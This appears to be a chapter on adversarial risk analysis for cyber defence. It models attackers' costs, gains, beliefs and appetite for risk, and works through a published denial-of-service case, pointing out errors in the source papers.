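The backups are a hidden defence, like the one in the one-asset problem. The Attacker's decision does not depend on whether the home has them, so their only benefit is to reduce harm. They are still worth buying because attacks are likely and they are cheap compared with a ransom. Announcing them would not deter him either, because the attack would still be worth about €12,000 to him even if he knew they worked 80% of the time.

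Some of Rajala's simplifications affect the advice. Criminals increasingly threaten to publish stolen files as well as encrypting them, and backups don't prevent publication. Rajala acknowledges this, but an 80% chance that backups end the extortion seems high for a home whose main asset is confidential patient records. The model also makes the Attacker risk-seeking, but applies this preference to his average payoff instead of to each possible payoff. He therefore attacks whenever the average is above zero, just as a risk-neutral Attacker would.

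The model also simplifies the ransom stage by having the Attacker assume that any victim who reaches it will pay, so the home has no distribution for what he expects it to do. If he were unsure, attacking a home with the recommended portfolio would be worth €39,000 times the chance of payment, minus €5,000. He would stay away only if he thought the chance was below about 13%. A promise never to pay is unlikely to persuade him of that, because once he has the files, paying is the home's cheapest option. Rajala suggests that this could be an argument for laws against ransom payments, which would make a refusal easier to believe.

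## Putting distributions on the attacker's preferences and beliefs

The one-asset problem used ranges that kept the arithmetic short, such as a gain from 0 to 400. A real Defender has to get her ranges from evidence, most of it indirect because the Attacker won't answer her questions.

### Three uncertainties

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several methods to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material. They point out that an analyst can treat a terrorist's choice either as something the Defender is uncertain about or as a decision of his own. Banks and colleagues credit them with ARA's three kinds of uncertainty, which enter the simulation at different points:

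| Uncertainty | Example | Place in the simulation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatory: the outcome, given both sides' choices | Whether a stolen password still works | Averaged inside each expected utility | Tests and incident data improve the estimate, but chance remains |
| Epistemic: his utilities, beliefs and resources | What he could sell the files for | Drawn afresh for each simulated Attacker | Evidence about him |
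| Concept: the way he decides | Whether he compares targets or tries every address on a list | Drawn first, before his inputs | A long record of his choices |

### Goals, gains and costs

Suppose a ransomware gang is considering attacking a medium-sized firm. The Defender first needs to know the gang's goals, because they determine which consequences matter to it. She can look at whom similar groups have attacked, what they demanded afterwards, and how well her firm fits the pattern. *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* suggests using the frequency of similar attacks and the attractiveness of the target to this type of Attacker as clues.

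If the gang has several goals, the Defender can give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, put a Dirichlet distribution on the weights, whose draws always add up to 1. An expert supplies the average weights and one measure of spread. For example, she might give money an average weight of 0.7, disruption 0.2 and prestige 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the money weight. A weight with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(A + 1), where A is the sum of the distribution's parameters. So 0.0225 = 0.21/(A + 1), which makes A about 8.3 and the three parameters about 5.8, 1.7 and 0.8.

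This works for a single group with mixed motives, but not when the Defender doesn't know whether she faces a thief or a vandal, because the average of the two is an Attacker who may not exist and who might choose a target that neither would. The Defender should draw the Attacker's type first, then draw weights for that type.

Experts who can't put numbers on weights can often rank attacks by how much the Attacker would like them. Ríos Insua and colleagues describe a method by Wang and Bier that infers a distribution over the weights from such rankings. One version starts with a broad distribution and adjusts it as little as possible until the simulated Attackers rank the attacks in the same proportions as the experts do. It also allows for a goal that the analysts have not observed. The spread of the resulting distribution comes from disagreement among the experts, so it will be too narrow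 if they have all read the same threat report.

Evidence about the gang's gain includes published ransom payments, insurers' claims, and the firm's own estimate of what it would pay to get its files back. Ríos Insua and colleagues use a uniform distribution between a minimum and a maximum. This is easy to explain, but it makes a gain just below the maximum as likely as one in the middle, and a gain just above it impossible. People's uncertainty about sums of money is usually proportional, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve, often fits better. Suppose an expert's best guess is €200,000 and she is 90% sure that the gain is between €50,000 and €800,000. Each limit is a factor of four from her best guess, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 4/1.645, or 0.84.

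The Defender can treat the gang's costs the same way, perhaps with a median of €20,000 and a 90% range from €5,000 to €80,000. Her penetration testers can tell her how many days of skilled work an attack takes, and criminal markets show what access to a firm sells for.

Costs and gains are probably positively correlated, as Ríos Insua and colleagues note, because expensive attacks tend to aim for larger gains. A risk-neutral gang that thinks it has a 20% chance of success attacks when its cost is below 20% of its gain. With the two distributions above, the forecast probability of an attack is 0.72 if cost and gain are independent and 0.79 if their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5. The forecast rises with the correlation and reaches 1 when the correlation is 1.

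### The chance of success as he sees it

The Attacker acts on his own estimate of success, which may be wrong. The Defender can look at how often similar groups succeed, what her penetration testers achieved, and which controls an outsider can see. For a single event that either happens or doesn't, a beta distribution is convenient because it stays between 0 and 1. Given a mean m and a variance v, its two parameters are

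α = m(m(1 − m) − v)/v and β = (1 − m)(m(1 − m) − v)/v

A beta distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01 and parameters 3 and 12. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the parameters are 0.6 and 2.4. A parameter below 1 makes the distribution pile up at one end, in this case at 0, so the wider version describes a Defender who thinks the Attacker probably puts the chance near 0. She may not have meant that, and a quick plot of the distribution would show the pile-up.

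When there are several possible outcomes, Ríos Insua and colleagues again suggest a Dirichlet distribution. For a continuous outcome, such as the length of an outage, they suggest a Dirichlet process, which generates probability distributions that vary around a best guess.

Ríos Insua and colleagues' numerical example shows how easily a distribution can be given the wrong width. A user can reach a website by a safe but expensive route, by a cheap and risky protocol, or by the risky protocol with a security key. They assume that an attack on the unprotected protocol destroys on average 0.6 of her assets, with a standard deviation of 0.15. But the beta parameters they use, 0.36 and 0.24, give a *variance* of 0.15, which is a standard deviation of 0.39. With these parameters, nearly 60% of attacks destroy either less than a tenth of the assets or more than nine-tenths. The figures for the security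 key contain the same mistake.

The published parameters give a wider distribution than the stated standard deviation does, which matters because the user is risk-averse. With the published parameters, the unprotected protocol has an expected utility of −107, the worst of the three options. With the stated standard deviation, it has an expected utility of about −34, better than the safe route's −89. The security key is best in both cases, so the error doesn't change the recommendation, but it would if the key were not available.

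### The chance and cost of being caught

The Defender can often rank the probabilities the Attacker assigns to different outcomes even when she can't put numbers on them. Joshi and colleagues assume that a malicious insider thinks he is most likely to be identified if the organisation has detection tools and least likely if it relies on random audits. They also assume that he thinks identification is more likely after a failed attack than after a successful one, and more likely still after a large attack. The Defender can build such an ordering into the simulation by discarding any draw that violates it. She can also discard draws in which the Attacker thinks a defended system is easier to break into than an undefended one.

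The distribution for how harmful the attacker considers being caught often needs a point mass at zero. A gang in a country that does not extradite its hackers may see prosecution as no threat, while one elsewhere may see it as ruinous. A bell curve centred between these two views would peak at moderate values that fit neither gang.

To see how this enters the decision, let the Attacker's cost be c, his gain G, his chance of success π, the chance that he is caught if he fails q, and his loss if caught F. If he is risk-neutral, he attacks when πG − c − (1 − π)qF is above zero, which means when

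π > (c + qF)/(G + qF)

With c = €20,000, G = €200,000, F = €500,000 and q = 0.05, the Attacker needs a 20% chance of success before attacking is worthwhile. If q were 0.01, he would need about 12%, and if it were 0.2, he would need 40%. A Defender who convinces him that detection is likely may therefore deter him as much as one who makes the attack harder.

### Appetite for risk

Many ARA models assume that Attackers like risk, often using the exponential utility function e^(λx), where x is the Attacker's profit and a larger λ means a stronger preference for risk. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which models an opponent who alters data to fool an automated classifier, draws λ uniformly from a range. Ríos Insua and colleagues do the same for the criminal in the website example, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.0002 per euro.

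Few experts could say whether these values of λ are reasonable, so we convert them into a gamble. Suppose an attack costs €15,000 and brings in €30,000 if it succeeds. A risk-neutral Attacker needs a 50% chance of success to attack. With λ = 0.0001 he needs 18%, and with λ = 0.0002 only 5%. An expert can judge whether a gang would pay €15,000 for a one-in-twenty chance of €30,000. Most professional gangs probably would not, because they attack many victims and can average their returns over them. A lone hacker who wants to make his name might be different.

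The meaning of the coefficient also depends on the size of the stakes. A value of λ that seems moderate for an attack costing €1,000 implies reckless gambling for one costing €100,000, so the Defender should repeat the check when she reuses a coefficient in a new problem.

### Starting from the Defender's own estimate

The Defender usually has her own estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. A common shortcut, used in the one-asset problem, is to centre her distribution for the Attacker's belief on this estimate and add some spread. Ríos Insua and colleagues recommend this when she thinks his information is similar to hers.

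The shortcut fails when the defender knows something the attacker doesn't. If she has installed a control that no outsider can see, and it cuts the chance of a successful attack from 20% to 2%, her distribution for his belief should still be centred on about 20%, or on whatever he would expect of a firm like hers.

It also fails when the Attacker can find out more than the Defender knows, like the terrorist in Brown and Cox's example. In the one-asset problem with a gain anywhere from 0 to 400, the Defender expected to lose about 103 if she defended and 109 if she did not, after allowing for her uncertainty about his beliefs. Now suppose he can probe the asset cheaply and learn for certain whether an attack would work before he pays the 100. He then attacks if the attack would work and his gain is above 100.

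| | Chance that an attack would work | Chance that his gain is above 100 | Forecast | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 200 = 120 |
| Defended | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 100 + 0.15 × 200 = 130 |

She should now leave the asset undefended, although her own estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 have not changed. No amount of spread around 0.2 would have produced this result, because his belief after probing is either 0 or 1, and because every attack he launches succeeds, so she can't multiply the forecast by her original 20%. When the Attacker has information that the Defender lacks, his decision to attack is evidence that the attack will work, and she has to condition her estimate of success on it.

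### Asking for a threshold

Five or six distributions are a lot to ask of a busy expert. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, reduce the problem to two questions about one possible attack. They ask for the lowest chance of success at which the attacker would act, and the chance of success he thinks he has.

The answers are p_B and p_C. Give the Attacker's best outcome, success, a utility of 1 and his worst, failure, a utility of 0. Acting then has an expected utility equal to his chance of success, p_C. Staying away has some utility in between, and the chance of success at which he would be indifferent is equal to that utility, which is p_B. So he acts if p_B is less than p_C. The Defender is unsure of both numbers and replaces them with distributions P_B and P_C, and the forecast is

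Pr(P_B < P_C)

Ríos Insua and colleagues give an example with one threshold and two defences. They give P_B a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 2, whose mean is 1/3. They give P_C a uniform distribution from 0.5 to 1 if the system is undefended and from 0.1 to 0.4 if it is defended. The forecasts are 0.92 for the undefended system and 0.43 for the defended one.

If P_B and P_C both follow normal distributions, there is a formula. The difference P_C − P_B is then also normal, with mean p_C − p_B and some standard deviation σ, and the forecast is

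Φ((p_C − p_B)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the expert thinks the gang needs about a 50% chance of success, give or take 0.10, and believes it has about 40%, give or take 0.15, where both margins are standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, σ = √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18. The forecast is Φ(−0.1/0.18) = Φ(−0.55), or about 0.29.

Gomez and colleagues print this formula with σ² in place of σ, though they define σ² as the variance of the difference. An analyst who copied it would divide by 0.0325 and get Φ(−3.1), or about 0.001. The analyst would then effectively ignore an attack that the expert thinks has nearly a one-in-three chance.

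Under the normal formula, the forecast approaches 0.5 as σ grows, whatever the expert's best guesses are. An expert who knows nothing about the Attacker will therefore forecast a 50% chance of an attack, which may be far too high for a small firm that no one has ever targeted. When σ is large, the Defender should compare the forecast with the rate of attacks on similar firms and revisit the two questions if the gap is large.

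The threshold combines the attacker's gain, his costs, his fear of being caught and his taste for risk. This saves effort if the defences under consideration only make an attack less likely to succeed, because the expert can give one threshold and a separate p_C for each defence. A defence that makes the attack more expensive or the attacker easier to catch also raises the threshold, so the expert has to give a new one.

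In an experiment by Gomez and colleagues, forecasts built from answers to the two questions were somewhat more accurate than direct guesses, which is some evidence that the questions are worth asking. A theoretical argument by Ríos Insua and colleagues is much weaker. They compare the variance of the ARA forecast with that of a direct guess, which they treat as almost completely uninformed. The variance is about 0.000022 for ARA and 0.056 for the guess, and they conclude that ARA tends to be more precise.

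But the second figure reflects only simulation noise. They fixed the distributions and repeated the simulation 10,000 times with 10,000 draws each. The forecast for an undefended system is 2/3, so the usual formula for the variance of a probability simulated with K draws, p(1 − p)/K, gives 0.22/10,000 = 0.000022. The comparison leaves out the uncertainty that matters, which is the expert's uncertainty about which distributions to use.

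### Attackers who do not maximise expected utility

All these forecasts assume that the Attacker picks the option with the highest expected utility. Gomez and colleagues also try two rules under which he only tends to. The logit rule, the same formula as quantal response, makes the probability of acting e^(λp_C)/(e^(λp_C) + e^(λp_B)), and they set λ to 1. The ratio rule makes it p_C/(p_C + p_B). The table compares the rules, using σ = 0.18 for the normal formula:

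| p_B | p_C | Strict maximiser, both numbers known | Normal formula | Logit, λ = 1 | Logit, λ = 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | >0.99 | 0.65 | >0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | <0.01 | 0.31 | <0.01 | 0.10 |

With λ = 1, the logit rule always gives a probability between 0.27 and 0.73, because p_B and p_C both lie between 0 and 1. It gives a 31% chance of acting to someone who wants a 90% chance of success and thinks he has 10%. Keeping probabilities this close to 50% may help an untrained forecaster, who is often wrong, but it seems a poor description of a professional criminal. The ratio rule depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 to both numbers in the top row changes the result from 0.44 to 0.48, although utilities that differ only by a constant describe the same preferences. The Defender should use this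 rule only with the scale fixed from worst outcome to best, as Gomez and colleagues do.

The normal formula and the logit rule with λ = 10 give almost the same forecasts, although only the logit rule makes the Attacker's own choice partly random. This difference matters when the Defender forecasts his next attack. She learns something lasting about his preferences from seeing him attack once if her uncertainty is about those preferences, but much less if it comes only from the randomness of his choice.

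Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people depart from expected utility in laboratory gambles. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and overweight small probabilities while underweighting large ones. With the average parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, an 80% chance of a gain counts as about 61%, and a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%.

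In the one-asset problem, an Attacker like this is less willing to attack. He would stake 100 on an 80% chance of success only for a gain above about 195, compared with 125 for a risk-neutral Attacker. If his gain could be anywhere from 0 to 400, the forecast for the undefended asset falls from 0.69 to 0.51, and the Defender's expected loss without defence falls from 110 to 82. Since the defence costs 100, she should no longer buy it. The effect reverses when success is very unlikely. At a 1% chance, he needs a gain of about 64 times his stake, while a risk-neutral Attacker needs 100 times. It is uncertain whether experienced criminals behave like laboratory volunteers, so it seems best to treat prospect theory as one possibility among several.

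Rios Insua (2017), in *Expert judgement and adversarial problems*, lists prospect theory alongside non-strategic, equilibrium-seeking, level-k and mirroring opponents, and combines them by giving each a probability. In the one-asset problem, the Attacker sees the defence, so his reasoning about the Defender matters less. Suppose she gives 0.6 to a risk-neutral maximiser, 0.25 to a prospect-theory Attacker, and 0.15 to an automated campaign that hits half of all firms regardless of their defences:

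| Defence | Forecast | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.51 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.62 | 0.62 × 160 = 99 |
| Defended | 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 100 + 0.075 × 40 = 103 |

The options are now nearly equal, with not defending slightly ahead. The campaign matters more for the defended asset than you would expect from its probability, because the defence deters the other two but not the campaign.

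### Parameters from threat intelligence

The weights and ranges in most ARA models of cybersecurity come from the analysts' own judgement. In *From Threat Intelligence to Decision Theory*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) have tried to replace them with data from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. They study a system that monitors a network for intrusions, including kinds it has not seen before.

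Raj and colleagues start from 33 real campaigns, which they turn into more than 8,000 attack chains using an existing program that predicts sequences of attack steps. They estimate the Attacker's effort, resource cost, benefit and chance of being detected from the permissions a technique needs, the number of known countermeasures to it, its position in the attack sequence, and severity scores from a US system for rating cyber incidents. For the Defender, they estimate how likely each threat is from how many groups use the technique, and they take the costs of missed attacks and false alarms from similar records. They leave a few weights adjustable and vary them to see how much the weights matter.

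This gives analysts a starting point that others can check and repeat, unlike a private guess. But the data record attackers' actions, not the preferences that a utility function describes. Severity scores measure harm to the victim. That harm may rise with the profit of a gang that sells data, but a destructive attack on a hospital can be severe and earn nothing. The number of countermeasures to a technique is also a weak guide to the chance of detection. A technique may have many countermeasures because it is hard to stop, and the Attacker cares about which ones this firm has installed.

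ATT&CK also doesn't record the firms that attackers looked at and left alone, which would show what deters them. The catalogue depends on what victims and security companies report. Cyentia's *Transforming Cyber Threat Intelligence into Security Action with MITRE ATT&CK* found that some techniques often go unreported and that reporting is sparse in some sectors, so a technique that few groups appear to use may just rarely be noticed. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on ATT&CK, found too few studies of how well ATT&CK supports intrusion detection in real settings or how to adapt it to new threats.

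The 8,000 chains in the dataset are recombinations of 33 campaigns, so the Defender should set the width of her distributions as though she had at most 33 observations. Raj and colleagues check their utility functions against the campaigns' severity scores, but those scores are also among the inputs. Agreement therefore shows that the calculation is consistent, but is weak evidence that it captures what attackers value.

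### Why costs and capabilities date quickly

The Attacker's goals change slowly. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale. A 2024 estimate of a gang's costs is therefore probably out of date, though an estimate of its motives from the same year may still be good.

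In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers combine software written for security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and the NCSC thinks standard good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. So the new tools seem to have changed the cost of an attack more than its chance of success against a well-run firm. Johnson also reports that an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes.

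A Defender can roughly estimate the new costs from what friendly testers spend on similar work. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government case study, reports that AI use cost £13,000 for a month of searching for weaknesses across nine government organisations, or about £1,400 each. These figures exclude staff time, and an outsider may not have the same access.

Some attackers cannot use AI tools well. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an AI-run ransomware attack in which the model may have invented the bitcoin address for payment and did not encrypt the victim's data in a recoverable form. An Attacker like that has low costs and is unlikely to collect a ransom, but the victim still loses its files. The Attacker's gain and the victim's loss therefore need separate estimates.

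In the one-asset problem, suppose the tools cut the cost of an attack from 100 to 40 and change nothing else. A risk-neutral Attacker then attacks the undefended asset if his gain is above 50, and the defended one if it is above 200. If his gain is uniformly distributed from 0 to 400, the forecast probability of attack rises from 0.69 to 0.875 for the undefended asset and from 0 to 0.5 for the defended one. The defence is still worth buying, since the expected loss is 120 with it and 140 without. But a Defender who relied on the old forecast would think the defended asset was safe, and might have cancelled her insurance or her response plan, when the asset now has a 10% chance of a breach.

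The evidence about who is attacking is also getting worse. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that the number of techniques and tools an attacker uses no longer shows how dangerous he is. If so, the Defender needs wider distributions for capability and should be slow to dismiss an Attacker who looks unskilled.

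The NCSC says that current AI tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be built for stealth (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Stealthier tools would lower the Attacker's chance of being caught as well as his costs. By early December the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculus for all organisations.

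The Defender can record, next to each forecast, the input value at which it would change. In the one-asset problem, the forecast of zero for the defended asset holds only while an attack costs more than 80, because below that an Attacker with the largest possible gain of 400 would find it worthwhile. If she has reason to think the cost has fallen below 80, she should run the analysis again.

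## A full case with a denial-of-service attack

The one-asset problem had one threat and one control, but a real firm chooses among many controls, and some of its threats are accidents. Rios Insua and colleagues worked through such a case, first in a preprint and then in *Risk Analysis*. Their Defender is a Spanish company with 60 staff and 90 computers that manages documents online. A fire could damage its offices, viruses could infect its computers, and a competitor might flood its website with traffic to win over its customers. The company wants the best set of protections for one year. Rios Insua and colleagues simplified the case and masked its data for confidentiality, but they print nearly all the inputs, so a reader can check the recommendation by hand.

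### What the firm can buy

The offices are worth €5 million and the computers €200,000. The firm has half of its market, and expects that half to bring in €1.5 million of profit next year. It can buy any of these, with traffic filtering sold by capacity in gigabits per second (gbps):

| Option | Price per year | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-fire system | €1,500 | Shortens fires |
| Firewall | €2,250 | Cuts each computer's monthly chance of infection from 33% to 0.5% |
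| Safety and security procedures | €2,000 | Halve the chance of infection |
| Traffic filtering | €2,400, €3,600, €4,800 or €12,000 | Absorbs 2, 5, 10 or 1,000 gbps |
| Traditional insurance | €300 to €500 | Pays 80% of fire damage |
| Cyber insurance | €200 to €300 | Pays 80% of the cost of removing viruses |
| Comprehensive insurance | €500 to €700 | Pays both |

Three yes-or-no controls and five levels of filtering (including none) give the firm 40 possible portfolios, and four insurance choices bring the total to 160 combinations. Because the premium depends on the controls, Rios Insua and colleagues have the firm choose its insurance after its controls. In this model, no policy covers the loss of customers during an attack.

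### Fire and viruses

Fires and viruses don't react to the firm's defences, so ordinary risk analysis is enough for them. The fire brigade in Vitoria recorded 147 fires in industrial buildings over five years, which gives a risk of about 2.2% per building per year. Rios Insua and colleagues assume that damage grows in proportion to a fire's duration and is total after two hours. With their distributions, an average fire destroys about 49% of the offices and computers without the anti-fire system and 21% with it. The system costs €1,500 and reduces the expected loss by about €32,500 a year, from €55,700 to €23,200.

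In the model, the firm has 356 virus infections a year if it does nothing. Each costs €31 to repair and about €14 in lost staff time, so the yearly total is about €16,000. The firewall reduces this to five infections and about €240. The procedures cost €2,000 and would save €7,900 without a firewall, but only about €120 with one.

The 33% monthly infection rate seems too high, because it comes from a worldwide rate that more naturally describes the share of computers infected at a given time. The firewall would still be worth its price at a third of that rate, even if insurance paid most of the repair bills.

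### The competitor's problem

The competitor sees how much filtering the firm has and then chooses how many attacks to launch, from 0 to 30. The Defender's model of him has these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of an attack | €792, for a day's hire of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) |
| Strength of an attack | About 5 gbps, with some uncertainty |
| Length of a successful attack | 3 to 6 hours on average |
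| Gain | All the profit the firm loses |
| Chance of detection | Averages 0.2% per attack |
| Penalty if detected | Averages €2.43 million, with a standard deviation of €400,000 |
| Utility | His profit, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, raised to a power between 8 and 10 |

Most of the penalty is the €1.5 million the attacker would lose if the authorities suspended his business. The rest is damage to his reputation, compensation, fines and legal costs. The power of 8 to 10 in his utility function makes him extremely risk-seeking.

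An attack succeeds if its traffic exceeds the filtering capacity, and the site is then down for about four hours. The firm would lose its whole market share after five to eight days of downtime, so an hour offline costs about €10,200 and a successful attack about €40,600.

Rios Insua and colleagues forecast the number of attacks with the usual Monte Carlo loop. The first two columns of figures below summarise their forecast, and the others follow from their inputs for the Defender.

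| Filtering | Range of attacks forecast | Average number | Chance that one attack succeeds | Price plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 to 30 | 28 | 100% | €1.13 million |
| 2 gbps | 18 to 30 | 28 | 95% | €1.07 million |
| 5 gbps | 12 to 30 | 27 | 44% | €479,000 |
| 10 gbps | 1 to 30 | 21 | 3% | €30,000 |
| 1,000 gbps | 0 | 0 | 0% | €12,000 |

The 10 gbps plan prevents almost all the damage without deterring the competitor. The largest plan does both.

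### The recommendation

The Defender adds up the damage from all three threats, the price of the controls and the premium, and subtracts what the insurer pays. She then converts the total cost *c* into a utility,

u(c) = (exp(1 − c/7,000,000) − 1)/(e − 1)

which is 1 when she loses nothing and 0 when she loses €7 million. The best combination is 1,000 gbps of filtering, a firewall, an anti-fire system and comprehensive insurance, with an expected utility of 0.9954. The runner-up replaces comprehensive insurance with traditional insurance and scores 0.9950. The worst combination scores 0.8242. With a budget of €8,000, the best choice is a firewall, 10 gbps of filtering and comprehensive insurance, for €7,650.

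A hand calculation reproduces the top score. The recommended controls and insurance cost about €16,250. The firm's share of fire damage adds about €4,600 on average, and viruses add about €100. The total of about €21,000 gives a utility of 0.9953.

The lowest score is harder to reproduce. With the printed inputs, a firm with no protection expects to lose about €1.13 million to the competitor's attacks and €72,000 to fire and viruses, which gives a utility of about 0.75. The published score of 0.82 implies that the attacks cost only about €760,000, so the program behind the results probably differs somewhat from the printed inputs. The recommendation is the same in both cases, because either loss is far more than the price of filtering.

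### A missing conversion and repeated results

The preprint's formula for the profit lost to attacks is

m = min(1,500,000, l × r)

where *l* is the hours of downtime and *r* is the share of the market lost per hour, between 0.0026 and 0.00417. For 110 hours of downtime, l × r is about 0.37. This is a share of the market, but the formula treats it as an amount in euros. With a loss of 37 cents, nobody would attack or buy filtering, and a firm with no protection at all would score about 0.99. The preprint's own results are nothing like this, so the error was probably in the text and not in the program.

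The published version corrects the formula to

m = min(1,500,000, 3,000,000 × l × r)

where €3 million is the value of the whole market. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019), a version of the paper by Ekin and colleagues, solves the competitor's part of the case again and prints the multiplier as 30,000,000. That is probably a misprint, as half the market is worth €1.5 million. An analyst who uses the case as a template should take the formula from the published version.

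The published version also reports 20,000 simulation draws, compared with 1,000 in the preprint. But the printed probabilities in the attack forecast and the printed scores for the top and bottom combinations are identical in both versions. A new simulation would almost certainly have changed some of these numbers, so the published results seem to come from the original 1,000 draws.

Only some of the labels changed between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, the worst combination was an anti-fire system alone, which ranked below no protection. This cannot be right, since the system saves far more than it costs. The published version gives that lowest score to the firm with no protection.

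### Would he attack a firm with 10 gbps of filtering?

In the published forecast, the competitor always attacks a firm with 10 gbps of filtering. On average figures, however, he would lose about €4,500 per attack. An attack has about a 3% chance of earning him €40,600, or €1,200 on average. It costs €792 to launch, and a 0.2% chance of a €2.43 million penalty costs him another €4,860 on average.

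But the Defender doesn't know the Attacker's beliefs, and some of the simulated competitors are more optimistic than this. In a rough calculation that allows for the spread in their beliefs about attack strength and detection, about one in eight would attack if they were all risk-neutral.

The assumed appetite for risk greatly increases the share of simulated competitors who attack. The size of the effect depends on the range used to rescale the competitor's profit, which Rios Insua and colleagues don't give. Suppose it runs from a loss of €3.65 million (a severe penalty plus the cost of 30 attacks) to a gain of €1.5 million. Raising the rescaled profit to the power of 9 then gives staying away a utility of only 0.045, so a penalty can't reduce the competitor's utility by more than that. The €2.43 million penalty weighs about as much as one of €400,000 would for a risk-neutral competitor,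 and about half of the simulated competitors would attack.

A competitor this fond of risk would also accept a 5% chance of gaining €1.5 million and a 95% chance of losing €2.43 million. A risk-neutral one would need a 62% chance of winning. I doubt an established business would accept a 5% chance, especially when the penalty includes being shut down.

Even with this appetite for risk, only about half of the simulated competitors attack, whereas all of them do in the published forecast. The shape of the forecast suggests a reason. A competitor who expects to profit from one attack should usually expect to profit from the next, so most of the probability should be on 0 or 30 attacks. With 5 gbps of filtering, for example, each attack earns a competitor about €17,900 on average, so nearly every one should launch all 30, but only 20% do in the published forecast.

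This pattern could arise if the program averages over too few random outcomes when it estimates the utility of each number of attacks. It would then tend to pick whichever number had a high estimate by chance. Chance can't raise the estimate for staying away, and is more likely to raise it for larger numbers of attacks. With 10 gbps of filtering, the published probabilities rise gradually from 0.001 for one attack to 0.089 for 30, and the probability of staying away is zero. This explanation is inferred from the results, not from the program itself.

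*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* used a different algorithm and found a mixture of high and low numbers of attacks at 10 Gbps. Small changes in the assumptions about the competitor greatly changed his best choice. These results are closer to the hand calculation.

The choice between the two largest plans depends on the forecast. The 1,000 gbps plan costs €7,200 more than the 10 gbps plan, and each attack costs a firm with the 10 gbps plan about €1,190 on average. The larger plan is worth buying if the firm expects more than six attacks. A 20% chance of a full campaign of 30 attacks corresponds to six expected attacks.

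| Model of the competitor | Average number of attacks at 10 gbps | Price plus expected loss at 10 gbps | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 21 | €30,000 | 1,000 gbps |
| Same appetite for risk, calculated by hand | About 15 | €23,000 | 1,000 gbps |
| Risk-neutral, calculated by hand | About 4 | €9,000 | 10 gbps |

The recommendation holds despite the apparent simulation error, but not under the assumption that the competitor loves risk. The Defender should ask her experts whether the chance of a full campaign against 10 gbps is above or below 20%.

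The recommendation also depends on which plans are available. In the original case, Rios Insua and colleagues offer the firm nothing between 10 and 1,000 gbps, so it buys 1,000 gbps, the only plan that deters the competitor. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* offers plans in steps of 5 gbps and recommends 15 gbps, the cheapest plan that deters the competitor.

The larger example by Wang and Neil is a simplified version of this case, in which the competitor maximises his profit in euros. They recommend 5 gbps of filtering, even though they expect 30 attacks against it, and report a utility of −3,605 for the Defender. Since the plan costs €3,600, that leaves only €5 of damage from the 30 attacks. But the attacks would cost the competitor nearly €24,000, so he would have no reason to launch them. By Wang and Neil's printed formulas, 30 attacks on this plan would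 do roughly €250,000 of damage, and 10 gbps of filtering would deter him for €4,800. Their recommendation therefore seems to be wrong for their own model.

### Whether the simulation can rank the best portfolios

The two best combinations differ by 0.0004 in expected utility, which is worth about €1,800 near the top of the scale. The only difference between them is that one has comprehensive insurance, which adds cover for virus removal. With a firewall, that cover pays out about €130 a year and costs €100 or €200 more, depending on which discount the insurer applies. The true difference in value between the combinations is therefore less than €100, and it is unclear which is better.

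The rest of the gap is noise, mostly from fires. A sample of 1,000 simulated years contains about 22 fires, some far more damaging than others. The standard error of the firm's average cost is about €1,100 for one combination. For the difference between two, it is about €1,600, because the program draws new random years for each. With 20,000 draws, the standard error of the difference would still be about €360. Separating the two policies reliably would take more than two million draws for each. Simulating both with the same fires would be much easier, because the noise would cancel out.

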